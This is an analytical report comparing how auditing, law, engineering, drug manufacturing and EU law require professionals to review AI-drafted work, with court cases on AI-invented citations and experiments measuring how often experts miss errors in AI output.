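|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does, its objective and the type of technology | A brief description, the version, any changes to its settings, and the data or prompts the team used |
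| Suitability | Criteria for when teams may use it | How the team judged that the audit met them, and how it ensured that the input data was complete and accurate |
| Reliability | Development history, governance and the main steps in certification | Evidence of central approval, unless the firm has approved the tool for every audit |
| Use of results | Training and guidance, including on automation bias | How the team used the output to reach a judgement or plan further work |

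If a firm bought the tool and cannot get its full development history, the FRC still expects the firm to record how using the tool meets auditing and ethical standards, which versions the vendor supports, and whether, when and how the vendor will update the tool.

The FRC has a lighter rule for tools that do not perform audit procedures, such as those that write first drafts of workpapers. A team may not have to mention such a tool on the audit file unless an experienced auditor would need to know about its use to understand the basis for the audit report or a significant matter that arose during the audit. For example, an associate who has read the minutes and taken notes could ask an AI tool to turn the notes into a memo, and the file might not mention the tool.

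The FRC reasons that too much documentation takes time away from work that could do more for audit quality. That makes sense if the associate has already done the audit work and the tool only improves the wording. But a tool that rewrites notes can also distort them, and a manager who doesn't know it was used might see no reason to compare the memo with the notes. The FRC permits a team to record the tool's use if this would help a reviewer understand the work. For an AI-drafted deliverable, one line on the file naming the tool and the person who checked the draft would take very little time to write.

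By contrast, the tool in the board-minutes example carries out part of the risk assessment. The auditor records its use on the audit file, along with how its output affected later work and the conclusions about the minutes. The team may document less if it checks every output against the cited sources, because its evidence then depends less on the tool.

### Other guidance for auditors

In October 2026, the AICPA issued a practice aid on companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' use of it. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the AICPA expects more of the partner personally than the FRC does in its guidance, which mostly addresses central teams. The partner should understand the tools the team is using, confirm that the firm has approved them and ensure that staff use them correctly. The AICPA also expects firms to consider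 the team's competence and plan how each audit will use AI. It plans to add more questions and answers on AI in the audit process.

The IAASB published its first guide on 11 November 2026. It explains what AI-enabled tools are, their life cycle, how responsibilities are split between the firm and the audit team, and how a firm can identify the risks. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, the guide on how audit teams should use and oversee tools will follow in April or May 2027. Many partners will sign their audits of December 2026 accounts before then.

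American auditors of public companies work mainly from general rules. AS 1201 makes no exception for drafting by software, so the partner must supervise the associate who used the tool and ensure that someone reviews the result. QC 1000 covers the firm's responsibility for its technology. CalCPA advises auditors to apply the existing standards to both the engagement and the firm rather than wait for one on AI. Neither AS 1201 nor QC 1000 specifies how much less review is acceptable when a tool has performed well in tests.

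### The objection to "professional judgement"

The FRC leaves almost every quantity in its guidance to professional judgement, including how broadly to define a use, how many deficiencies to tolerate in tests, where to put control points and how much to review. Two firms could buy the same tool, require very different amounts of review and both believe they comply. Firms also have a financial incentive to decide that less review is enough.

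DataSnipper, which sells audit software, interprets the guidance as deliberately allowing firms to divide checking differently. It says a large firm that built its own tool may invest more in design and testing, while a firm using an off-the-shelf product may do more review, and both can comply. This is harder on small firms, which buy more of their tools and may have to do more review with less staff time.

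Regulators reply that a single rule would not fit every tool and use. The two FRC examples support this, because requiring auditors to check every output would make contract selection pointless, while accepting good test results as enough would be risky for board minutes. The FRC also stresses that its guidance is not prescriptive and that it assesses firms only against the existing standards. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, describes the 2026 document as codifying good practice, not responding to deficiencies that the FRC had found.

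Participants at the IAASB's roundtables made a similar complaint. They considered ISQM 1 and ISA 220 (Revised) a strong foundation but wanted more practical clarity and more consistent interpretation by regulators (IAASB, 2026). The board chose guides that add no requirements. It can publish these sooner than a new standard, and they leave room for firms of different sizes. The guides may make firms' practices more consistent, but inspectors cannot enforce them.

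Flexible standards also have an advantage as models improve. DataSnipper reports a speaker's view that the expected level of human review could be very different within a few years. If a standard fixed today's level, firms might have to continue checks that no longer found errors. But flexibility would also let firms reduce their checks too early, so the argument for it is convincing only if firms have to show the evidence for their decisions.

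Auditors already combine judgement with a figure that others can examine. When they test a sample of a company's controls, the international standard on sampling leaves the sample size to them. They set a tolerable rate of deviation, which is the highest failure rate they will accept, and choose a sample size to match. Another auditor can then question the rate or check whether the sample was large enough.

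A firm could do the same for an AI tool. For the board-minutes tool, it might decide in advance that no more than 2% of relevant matters may be missing after review, then record the tool's omission rate in tests and the reviewers' catch rate. The FRC's documentation guidance calls for an explanation of why the firm is confident that the tool works, but not for a numerical limit or a measured catch rate. If the firm recorded the limit and both rates, an inspector could disagree with the 2% or find that the firm had not met it.

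## What do other professions require of the person who signs?

Audit standards leave the amount of checking largely to professional judgement. English courts are stricter and require lawyers who use AI for legal research to check the results against an authoritative source, however well the tool has performed before. American engineers must take part in the work they seal, and drug manufacturers must have a designated unit approve their documents. The European Union will require the makers of some AI systems to design them for human oversight.

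### False cases in English courts

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges in the High Court of Justice considered two cases in which lawyers had cited court decisions that did not exist.

In the first case, a man challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his housing needs. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the law requires councils to provide housing during such a review, although the statute only permits it. The council's solicitor could not find the five cases and asked for copies, but never received them. The barrister denied using AI for the research, and the court did not establish where the cases came from. The law centre that had hired the barrister did not normally check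 citations in barristers' work, so nobody on the client's side had looked them up.

The second case was an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The client had researched the law partly with AI tools, and his solicitor used the results in a witness statement without verifying them. A court assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted words or support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the claim.

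The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using it to advise a client or argue a case. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. A tax tribunal had suggested reducing the risk by telling the tool not to answer when unsure, but the court did not think this made a material difference.

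This rule works well against errors in what a draft says. Looking up each case exposes the invented ones, and reading the genuine ones shows whether they support the argument. The rule is much less effective against omissions. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of, but an AI draft could leave out an important decision that the solicitor has never come across. The solicitor would have to do some independent research to find it.

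In the housing case, a judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court later referred the barrister and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. It found grounds to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because of questions about the barrister's training and supervision. Contempt can bring up to two years in prison, but the person must have known that the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true, so carelessness alone is not enough.

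The High Court of Justice also noted that lawyers already had plenty of guidance on AI and concluded that publishing guidance was not enough. It told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had. Audit firms have a similar duty to manage quality across the firm, but an audit regulator can examine their arrangements before anything goes wrong.

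### American rules on supervision

In American federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that it rests on a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The best-known AI case under this rule is *Mata v Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer filed decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court ordered the lawyer to produce the decisions, the lawyer went back to ChatGPT for their contents, so any check this provided relied on the same tool that had made the error. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

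The American Bar Association writes model rules of professional conduct, which states adopt with changes. Model Rule 5.3 covers help from non-lawyers, including paralegals, investigators and outside document services. Managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to set up measures that give reasonable assurance that non-lawyers' conduct is compatible with a lawyer's duties. A lawyer who directly supervises a non-lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with those duties. Lawyers are also responsible for a non-lawyer's misconduct if they order or knowingly ratify it. Managers and supervisors are also responsible if they learn of the misconduct in time to limit the harm but do nothing.

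Like the rules on audit specialists, Rule 5.3 was written with people and outside businesses in mind. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, which makes it easier to apply to software. The rule's standard of reasonable efforts also suits software, because it does not require a supervising lawyer to guarantee every sentence a paralegal writes.

Formal Opinion 512 (2024), an advisory opinion from the ABA's ethics committee, applies the model rules to generative AI. Managing lawyers should set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and follow the policies. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the AI output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

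The committee gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read every contract. This is close to the FRC's reasoning about contract selection, in which good test results replace some review of the output. But the committee does not say how large the test set should be, and a small one can easily miss rare errors.

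The opinion also allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for the time spent instructing the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the time the tool saved. The client therefore pays for the checking. A lawyer or auditor working for a fixed fee has an incentive to check less, because every extra hour of checking reduces the profit on the job.

### Responsible charge in engineering

American engineers may put their seal on plans and reports only if the work was in their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines the term in *Responsible Charge*. The engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews the finished drawings does not meet the definition.

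North Carolina's licensing board says the engineer must know the scope, requirements and limitations of the work, and have the authority to change or reject it both during the work and at the end (NCBELS, 2024). The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the decisions in enough detail to show that they know the work. An engineer who had only read an AI-drafted plan might approve a correct pipe diameter but be unable to explain why a smaller one would not work.

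NSPE's ethics board has applied these ideas to AI drafts in a hypothetical case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced in September with other new cases. An experienced environmental engineer has to produce a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired, and the engineer drafts both documents with AI.

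The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but reviews the plans only briefly, despite never having used the drafting tool. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

The board concluded that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. It still found the engineer's conduct partly unethical, because the engineer had put the client's information into an open tool without permission and left out technical citations. The board also found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. It compared using AI to directing an intern, and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

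The board accepted the report mainly because the engineer had reviewed it thoroughly. That is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition, which excludes an engineer who only reviews a finished document. The engineer had also observed the site for over a year, gathered the information and refined the prompts, which may count as involvement in the work, but the board did not say how much involvement was necessary. The example also does not show that a thorough review of the plans would have failed, since comparing them with the local regulations should have revealed the missing safety features.

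The board also gave mixed guidance on disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that the AI's contribution was large enough to warrant telling the client, but concluded that engineers had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it. It advised them to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

In 2025, NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, adopted a position on AI that calls for independent checks of AI output before use and clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shared this position with the state's licensees and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

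NSPE's ethics board gives opinions, but the state boards control licences. According to training slides from NCDOT (2026), North Carolina's transportation department, the state board can discipline an engineer for practising outside their competence by restricting their area of practice, requiring further education or ordering a new examination.

### AI-written procedures at a drug manufacturer

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a small manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. Manufacturing Chemist reports that this is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name AI misuse as a breach of good manufacturing practice.

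According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner told inspectors that the company had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA said that the company had to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules, and that its failure to do so was a violation. The regulation it cited makes a company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorized person from that unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

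The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means gathering evidence that it reliably produces drugs of the right quality. The owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned this requirement. Someone who did not know the rule would not have found the gap by proofreading the AI-written procedures. The human clearance that the FDA demands can therefore prevent such omissions only if the person who clears the documents knows the regulations.

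The AI documents were one problem among many. The inspectors saw insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It stopped production, but the FDA does not attribute that decision to the findings on AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean the FDA was against AI. Companies that fail to correct violations risk seizure of their products or a court injunction.

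Another violation in the letter did not involve AI but is relevant to AI vendors. The company had accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Drug manufacturers may use a supplier's results for many properties of an ingredient, but they must test its identity themselves and validate the supplier's analyses at appropriate intervals. Similarly, an audit firm could use a vendor's accuracy figures but repeat some of the vendor's tests from time to time. On every audit, it would also make a basic check of its own, such as whether the tool had processed all twelve sets of minutes.

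### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law's text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
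- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely

High-risk systems include stand-alone AI for certain uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also include some AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Software that ranks job applicants would typically count as high-risk, but a tool that drafts audit memos or legal arguments for a private firm generally would not.

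The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also relaxed a duty on training, so organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

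Article 14 is unusual in naming a specific psychological bias, automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context of use as causes of the bias. They also examine how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. A provider can display a warning, but it can't control how much time an employer gives each reviewer. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even so, a regulator could more easily confirm that a reviewer had seen a warning than that the reviewer had remained aware of the bias.

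Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

The word "separately" matters because the manager in the imaginary audit read only the memo, so the associate's and manager's sign-offs do not amount to two checks against the minutes. To verify the memo separately, the manager would have to compare it with the minutes without relying on the associate's conclusion.

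### False references outside and inside the courtroom

Consultants often answer to no licensing board, so a client's main protection is the contract. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by Deloitte of a system that automates penalties for people on unemployment benefits. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

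The department published a corrected version that October, which disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte did not say whether the model had caused the errors, but it repaid the final instalment of its fee. Someone at the firm should have compared every reference and quotation with its source before delivering the report, and the department could have checked a few before publishing it.

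The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. The barrister in the London housing case similarly argued that the legal principles were sound even though the cited cases were not real. The High Court replied that this entirely missed the point. The same defence would not help an auditor whose file lacked the necessary evidence.

False citations in court have become common enough for the legal researcher Damien Charlotin to keep a public database of decisions about them. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025, many involving people who represented themselves. The total does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to draft over the same period. It also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. Opposing lawyers have every reason to look up a citation, but an audit memo has no opposing side to check it.

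Consequences vary widely. In a 2025 English case, a judge threw out a struck-off solicitor's grounds of appeal because the solicitor had cited 25 non-existent cases. In *Lacey v State Farm*, an American insurance dispute also from 2025, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm, who put the material into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. The official handling the dispute found the argument persuasive until he looked up the cases. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. The second firm's lawyers did not know the outline came from AI, and a note saying so might have prompted them to check it.

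### How the rules compare with those for auditors

| Work | Who is responsible | What they must do | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English legal research | Any lawyer who uses it, even if someone else did it | Check AI research against authoritative sources | Payment of costs, referral to a regulator, or prison for deliberate deception |
| American engineering | The engineer who applies the seal | Direct the work throughout and be able to explain the decisions | Limits on practice, further education or a new examination |
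| American drug manufacturing | The company's quality control unit | Review and clear AI-written documents | Warning letter, seizure or injunction |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The provider, with duties for the organization using the system | Make effective human oversight possible | For providers, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Audit | The partner, who may delegate review | Obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, with checks that depend on the risk | Inspection findings and disciplinary action |

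Auditors have much more detailed rules than lawyers for deciding how far to rely on someone else's work, based on the risk and on who did the work. The High Court's rule is the same whatever the risk and whoever did the work. That is reasonable for a filing with 45 citations, but an audit team could not apply it to every statement an AI tool makes about 2,000 contracts. Opinion 512 allows lawyers to vary their checks, but gives them far less guidance than auditors have on how to do so.

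Audit firms must also keep a file that shows an inspector what work the team did, even if nobody has noticed an error. The FDA can similarly inspect a manufacturer's records. Courts, by contrast, usually learn that a lawyer failed to check only after someone has found a false citation.

Auditors lack a fixed minimum check for AI drafts. A firm could adopt the lawyers' rule for its important memos and have someone open the source of every statement. An inspector could easily test whether staff had followed that rule.

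To look for omissions, the firm could borrow a practice from engineering. Before running the tool, the manager would list what the minutes might contain that matters to this audit, such as legal claims, loan problems or the loss of a customer. The manager would then search the minutes for each subject and be ready to explain to the partner why it did or did not affect the audit. This takes longer than approving a finished memo, but it gives the manager something other than the AI draft to compare with the minutes.

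## How often do professionals miss errors in AI output?

The rules for lawyers, engineers and auditors all depend on a competent person finding the errors in an AI draft. Researchers have tested how often that happens, usually by planting errors. The most informative recent experiments come mainly from medicine, and their results differ widely. Some groups missed most of the errors, while others rejected correct advice.

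### Physicians editing AI-drafted messages

American patients often write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft brief replies. The doctor reads the patient's message, edits the draft if necessary and sends it.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a typo in a medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of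 diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Since 22% of the drafts contained an error, roughly 15% of the replies would have reached patients with an error.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the substance. In the imaginary audit, the associate who changed a few phrases in the memo on the board minutes may have checked it no more carefully than these physicians checked their drafts.

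The ketoacidosis case is the most worrying for anyone who reviews summaries. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the problem, even though the child's symptoms were in a patient message they could read in a minute and recognizing them takes only ordinary medical knowledge. Twelve months of board minutes are much longer, and a legal claim in them may be harder to spot.

These figures are rough because the experiment had so few participants. If five of 20 physicians find an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. Every participant worked from AI drafts, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch. The patients were also fictitious. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

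Clinicians seem to treat drafts differently in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. A clinician who can ignore a draft will probably discard the obviously bad ones, which Biro's physicians had to deal with. But the pilots don't show how many errors remained after editing, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors clinicians caught.

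### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues' randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included a comparison group, which Biro's experiment lacked. The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references.

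Half of the physicians received the six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

Three other physicians then scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

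Those averages understate the effect of bad recommendations, because half of the second group's cases came with good ones. If that group did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the altered cases. The physicians would then have reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases with bad recommendations, either by rejecting them or by never reading them.

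The trial shows that a substantial problem remained after 20 hours of training. It does not show that the training was useless, since everyone had taken it. The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group that worked without AI, so it also does not show whether physicians would do better to avoid the tool.

An older experiment on mammograms produced much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

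| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion. Rating a mammogram takes fine visual judgement, so a radiologist torn between two categories may reasonably follow a suggestion, but a physician reading about a child with ketoacidosis has less excuse for doing so.

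### Splitting the difference with a pathology tool

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI tool that made its own mistakes. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

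The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used the tool. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had answered correctly without the tool changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from it.

This 7% can't be compared with the two-thirds that Biro's physicians missed, because Biro counted misses as a share of the faulty drafts, while Rosbach and colleagues counted reversals as a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those for which the tool was right. If the tool had been on the wrong side of 25% for a fifth of the images, for example, a 7% rate would mean that it misled experts in about a third of their estimates for those images. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely give the same answer twice when they estimate percentages by eye. No group repeated the task without the tool, so the study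 can't show how many.

The experts rarely had to choose between accepting and rejecting the tool's estimate, since they could settle on a number in between. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate, the weight is:

(F − I) ÷ (A − I)

Suppose an expert estimates 20%, the tool says 40% and the expert settles on 30%. The expert has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, the final answer is now on the wrong side of the 25% threshold, and the laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour and wrongly report that the patient has no mutation. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the tool's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own.

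Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are independent and about equally good, but it is a poor response to an estimate that is wrong. An auditor who calculates a £6 million write-down, sees an incorrect figure of £2 million in an AI memo and settles on £4 million has missed the error.

### Would reviewers treat a colleague's error differently?

People also miss mistakes in other people's work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether AI output gets an easier review by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers independently varied whether a label attributed the score to an AI system or a person and whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took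 part.

The researchers measured how far a mark remained from a fair one after the teacher had revised it. For harsh scores, the remaining gap was 22% larger when the mark was labelled as coming from AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For example, if teachers left a harsh mark five points too low when it was attributed to a colleague, they would leave it about six points too low when it was attributed to AI. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient scores.

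*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a gap between teachers' stated views of AI and their marking. A firm that surveyed its staff and found them wary of AI would therefore have little assurance about how they review AI drafts.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that it made almost no difference in a military task whether advice was said to come from an AI system or a human analyst. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from one of the two sources, and could change their answer.

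In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When that advice was wrong, the researchers' model predicts that a cadet would switch to it 8.3% of the time and a member of the public 18.2%. The raw rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count the rounds in which the advice was right.

The cadets' training, which includes the responsible use of AI, may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, which gave them good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, though they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes a cadet from other young people. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when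 AI was far more familiar.

In the same experiment, the researchers told some participants that the system or analyst had been extensively tested and others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from the source described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), although the researchers had decided at random which advice would be correct. Unlike that label, a firm's certification tests are real evidence. But an auditor who hears that a tool has passed them may still become more willing to accept its mistakes along with its correct output, so the firm would need to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch once they know the test results.

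### Objecting less when it takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task much like checking the figures that an AI tool has copied from a lease. They paid 2,784 American online workers £1.95 each to check ten figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers analysed the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

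Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The extra work made the second group more reluctant to object, so they accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68% for the second group and 66% for the first, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and time spent.

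Neither group did very well. A participant who rejected every figure without reading the tables would have scored 57%.

The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the figures that broke the task's definitions, for instance by not covering the whole company, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. In the lease example, a reviewer might similarly notice that the tool had copied £500,000 as £50,000 but miss that it had included three optional years that the accounting rules exclude.

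The participants were online workers, not professionals, and an auditor should know the accounting rules better than they knew the rules on emissions. The difference between copying errors and conceptual errors probably still applies to professionals to some extent. Anyone can find a copying error by comparing two numbers, but that comparison won't reveal a conceptual error.

### Auditors who discount good advice

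Experiments on auditors have found nearly the opposite problem. In 2022, Commerford and colleagues found that auditors discounted advice from an AI system more than the same advice from a human specialist, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

*Study* (Moone, 2026), an article from the University of Illinois's business school, describes two later experiments with highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands. The researchers, Pietsch, Peecher, Stirnkorb and Yamoah, suspected that auditors reject AI-supported advice partly to protect their self-respect. Audit firms now emphasize skills with AI, and many senior auditors built their careers on other skills. Participants ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest abilities (Illinois CPA Society, 2026).

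In the first experiment, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. All then worked on an audit case that included high-quality advice based partly on an AI system. Those who had written about a weakness discounted the advice severely, while those who had written about a strength relied on it much more. A second experiment added a control group that wrote about their journey to work. The researchers concluded that many auditors may already feel inadequate about AI, and therefore defensive towards it, without being reminded of a weakness.

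The advice in these experiments was good, so relying on it more was an improvement. The experiments do not show whether an auditor who feels more secure would also accept more bad advice.

Radiologists have underused AI too. In an earlier study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same patient. An auditor makes the same mistake by treating two AI outputs from the same defective scan as separate confirmation.

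People may underuse AI because they underestimate it or because they overestimate their own information, according to researchers interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In the researchers' work on fact-checking, overconfidence explained most of the underuse. Telling overconfident people how accurate the tool is might not help much, because they misjudge their own information.

AI assistance may also make people worse at finding errors in someone else's work, which is much of what an auditor does. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers and looked for errors in them. The study found that AI assistance gave teams no measurable advantage, and that teams with it detected fewer major errors. Because the errors were in the papers, the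 study does not measure how often people catch errors in AI output. The task was closer to that of an auditor who relies on an AI tool to find problems in a client's accounts.

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose to test a related effect on auditors. They predict that auditors who hand work to generative AI will feel less motivated and show worse judgement in the next task, even if that task doesn't involve AI.

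### How the same person can trust AI too much and too little

Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur together, so the results on auditors and on Biro's physicians do not necessarily conflict. A reviewer who cannot tell correct output from wrong output will accept some that is wrong and reject some that is correct. Suppose an AI tool makes 100 statements, 90 of them correct, and a reviewer rejects 20 roughly at random. On average, the reviewer rejects 18 correct statements and accepts eight wrong ones. Rejecting more statements in the same way would let fewer errors through but discard more correct statements.

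In the mammogram experiment, radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions and also rejected some correct ones. When the suggestion was right, they still gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time.

Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion, meaning that the participant did not switch to correct advice. These figures probably overstate the aversion, because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the correct advice and there was no reason to switch. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the analysis covered every easier round with AI advice. The researchers also caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

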